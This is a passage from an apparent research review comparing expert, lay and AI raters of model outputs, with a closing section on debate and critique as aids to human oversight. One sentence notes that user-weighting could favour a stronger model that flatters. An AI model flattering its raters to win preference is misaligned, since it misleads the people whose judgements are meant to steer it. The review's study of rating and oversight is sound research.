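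Creative writing has no correct answer to check ratings against. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges to compare passages by people and by AI, all imitating well-known authors. When the AI had only a prompt, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the AI further on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI in both cases, so they disagreed with the writers only when the AI had just a prompt.

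The lay judges mostly praised flow and clarity, while the writers discussed voice, imagery and syntax. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that, even after the AI's extra training, general readers favoured it by a wider margin than trained writers did. Whether lay judges were wrong about the earlier passages depends on whose taste the model is meant to serve.

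Agreement is poorest in ratings of summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives the agreement between crowdworkers and experts as 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency, where 0 again means chance. Negative values can arise when two groups use different parts of the scale, so they don't necessarily mean that the crowdworkers ranked summaries backwards. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. This could reflect lack of effort as well as lack of knowledge. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) names both exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor ratings.

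Neither Chi and colleagues nor Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained a model on each group's judgements, so their studies don't measure what is lost by using lay raters. Separating the effects of time pressure, incentives and subject knowledge would require a different design, in which the same people judge similar answers with and without a time limit, a bonus for accuracy and a short course in the subject.

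### Pooling ratings and helping raters

In Chi and colleagues' study, individual lay raters barely agreed about endorsement (0.08), but their averages tracked the experts moderately well. The 137,000 French votes likewise produce a ranking that roughly follows ability, although each vote carries little information. Pooling doesn't remove shared errors, though, and a majority vote still missed two fifths of the endorsement.

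Researchers can also give better raters more weight. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise during training, whereas most systems take a majority vote. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows unpaid users pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and treats users who pick the stronger model's answer more often as more attentive. This should filter out people who click at random, but it would also discount a careful user who valued something the weaker model did better, and give more weight to an attentive user who liked flattery if the stronger model flattered more.

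Another option is to replace lay raters with AI. In Chi and colleagues' table, both AI judges match the experts more closely than the lay average does. On summaries, two AI judges agreed with experts more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance, but not on fluency. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) states that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases and that only the best human ratings can still improve them.

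However, agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), an AI judge and clinicians assessed whether medical answers left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time. For one answer, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A clinician who saw both lists might catch more omissions than either list contains alone, but replacing the clinician with the AI would lose the warning about falling weights.

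Evidence that AI can help people judge, instead of judging for them, is more mixed. One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Two studies of debate on long reading passages, both cited by Wen and colleagues, reached the conclusions in their titles: *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Other methods have a model criticise an answer or write test cases for a program. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tried such help on subtle, misleading errors. Their own raters had no such help, because the researchers disabled copying in the programming task so that raters couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.
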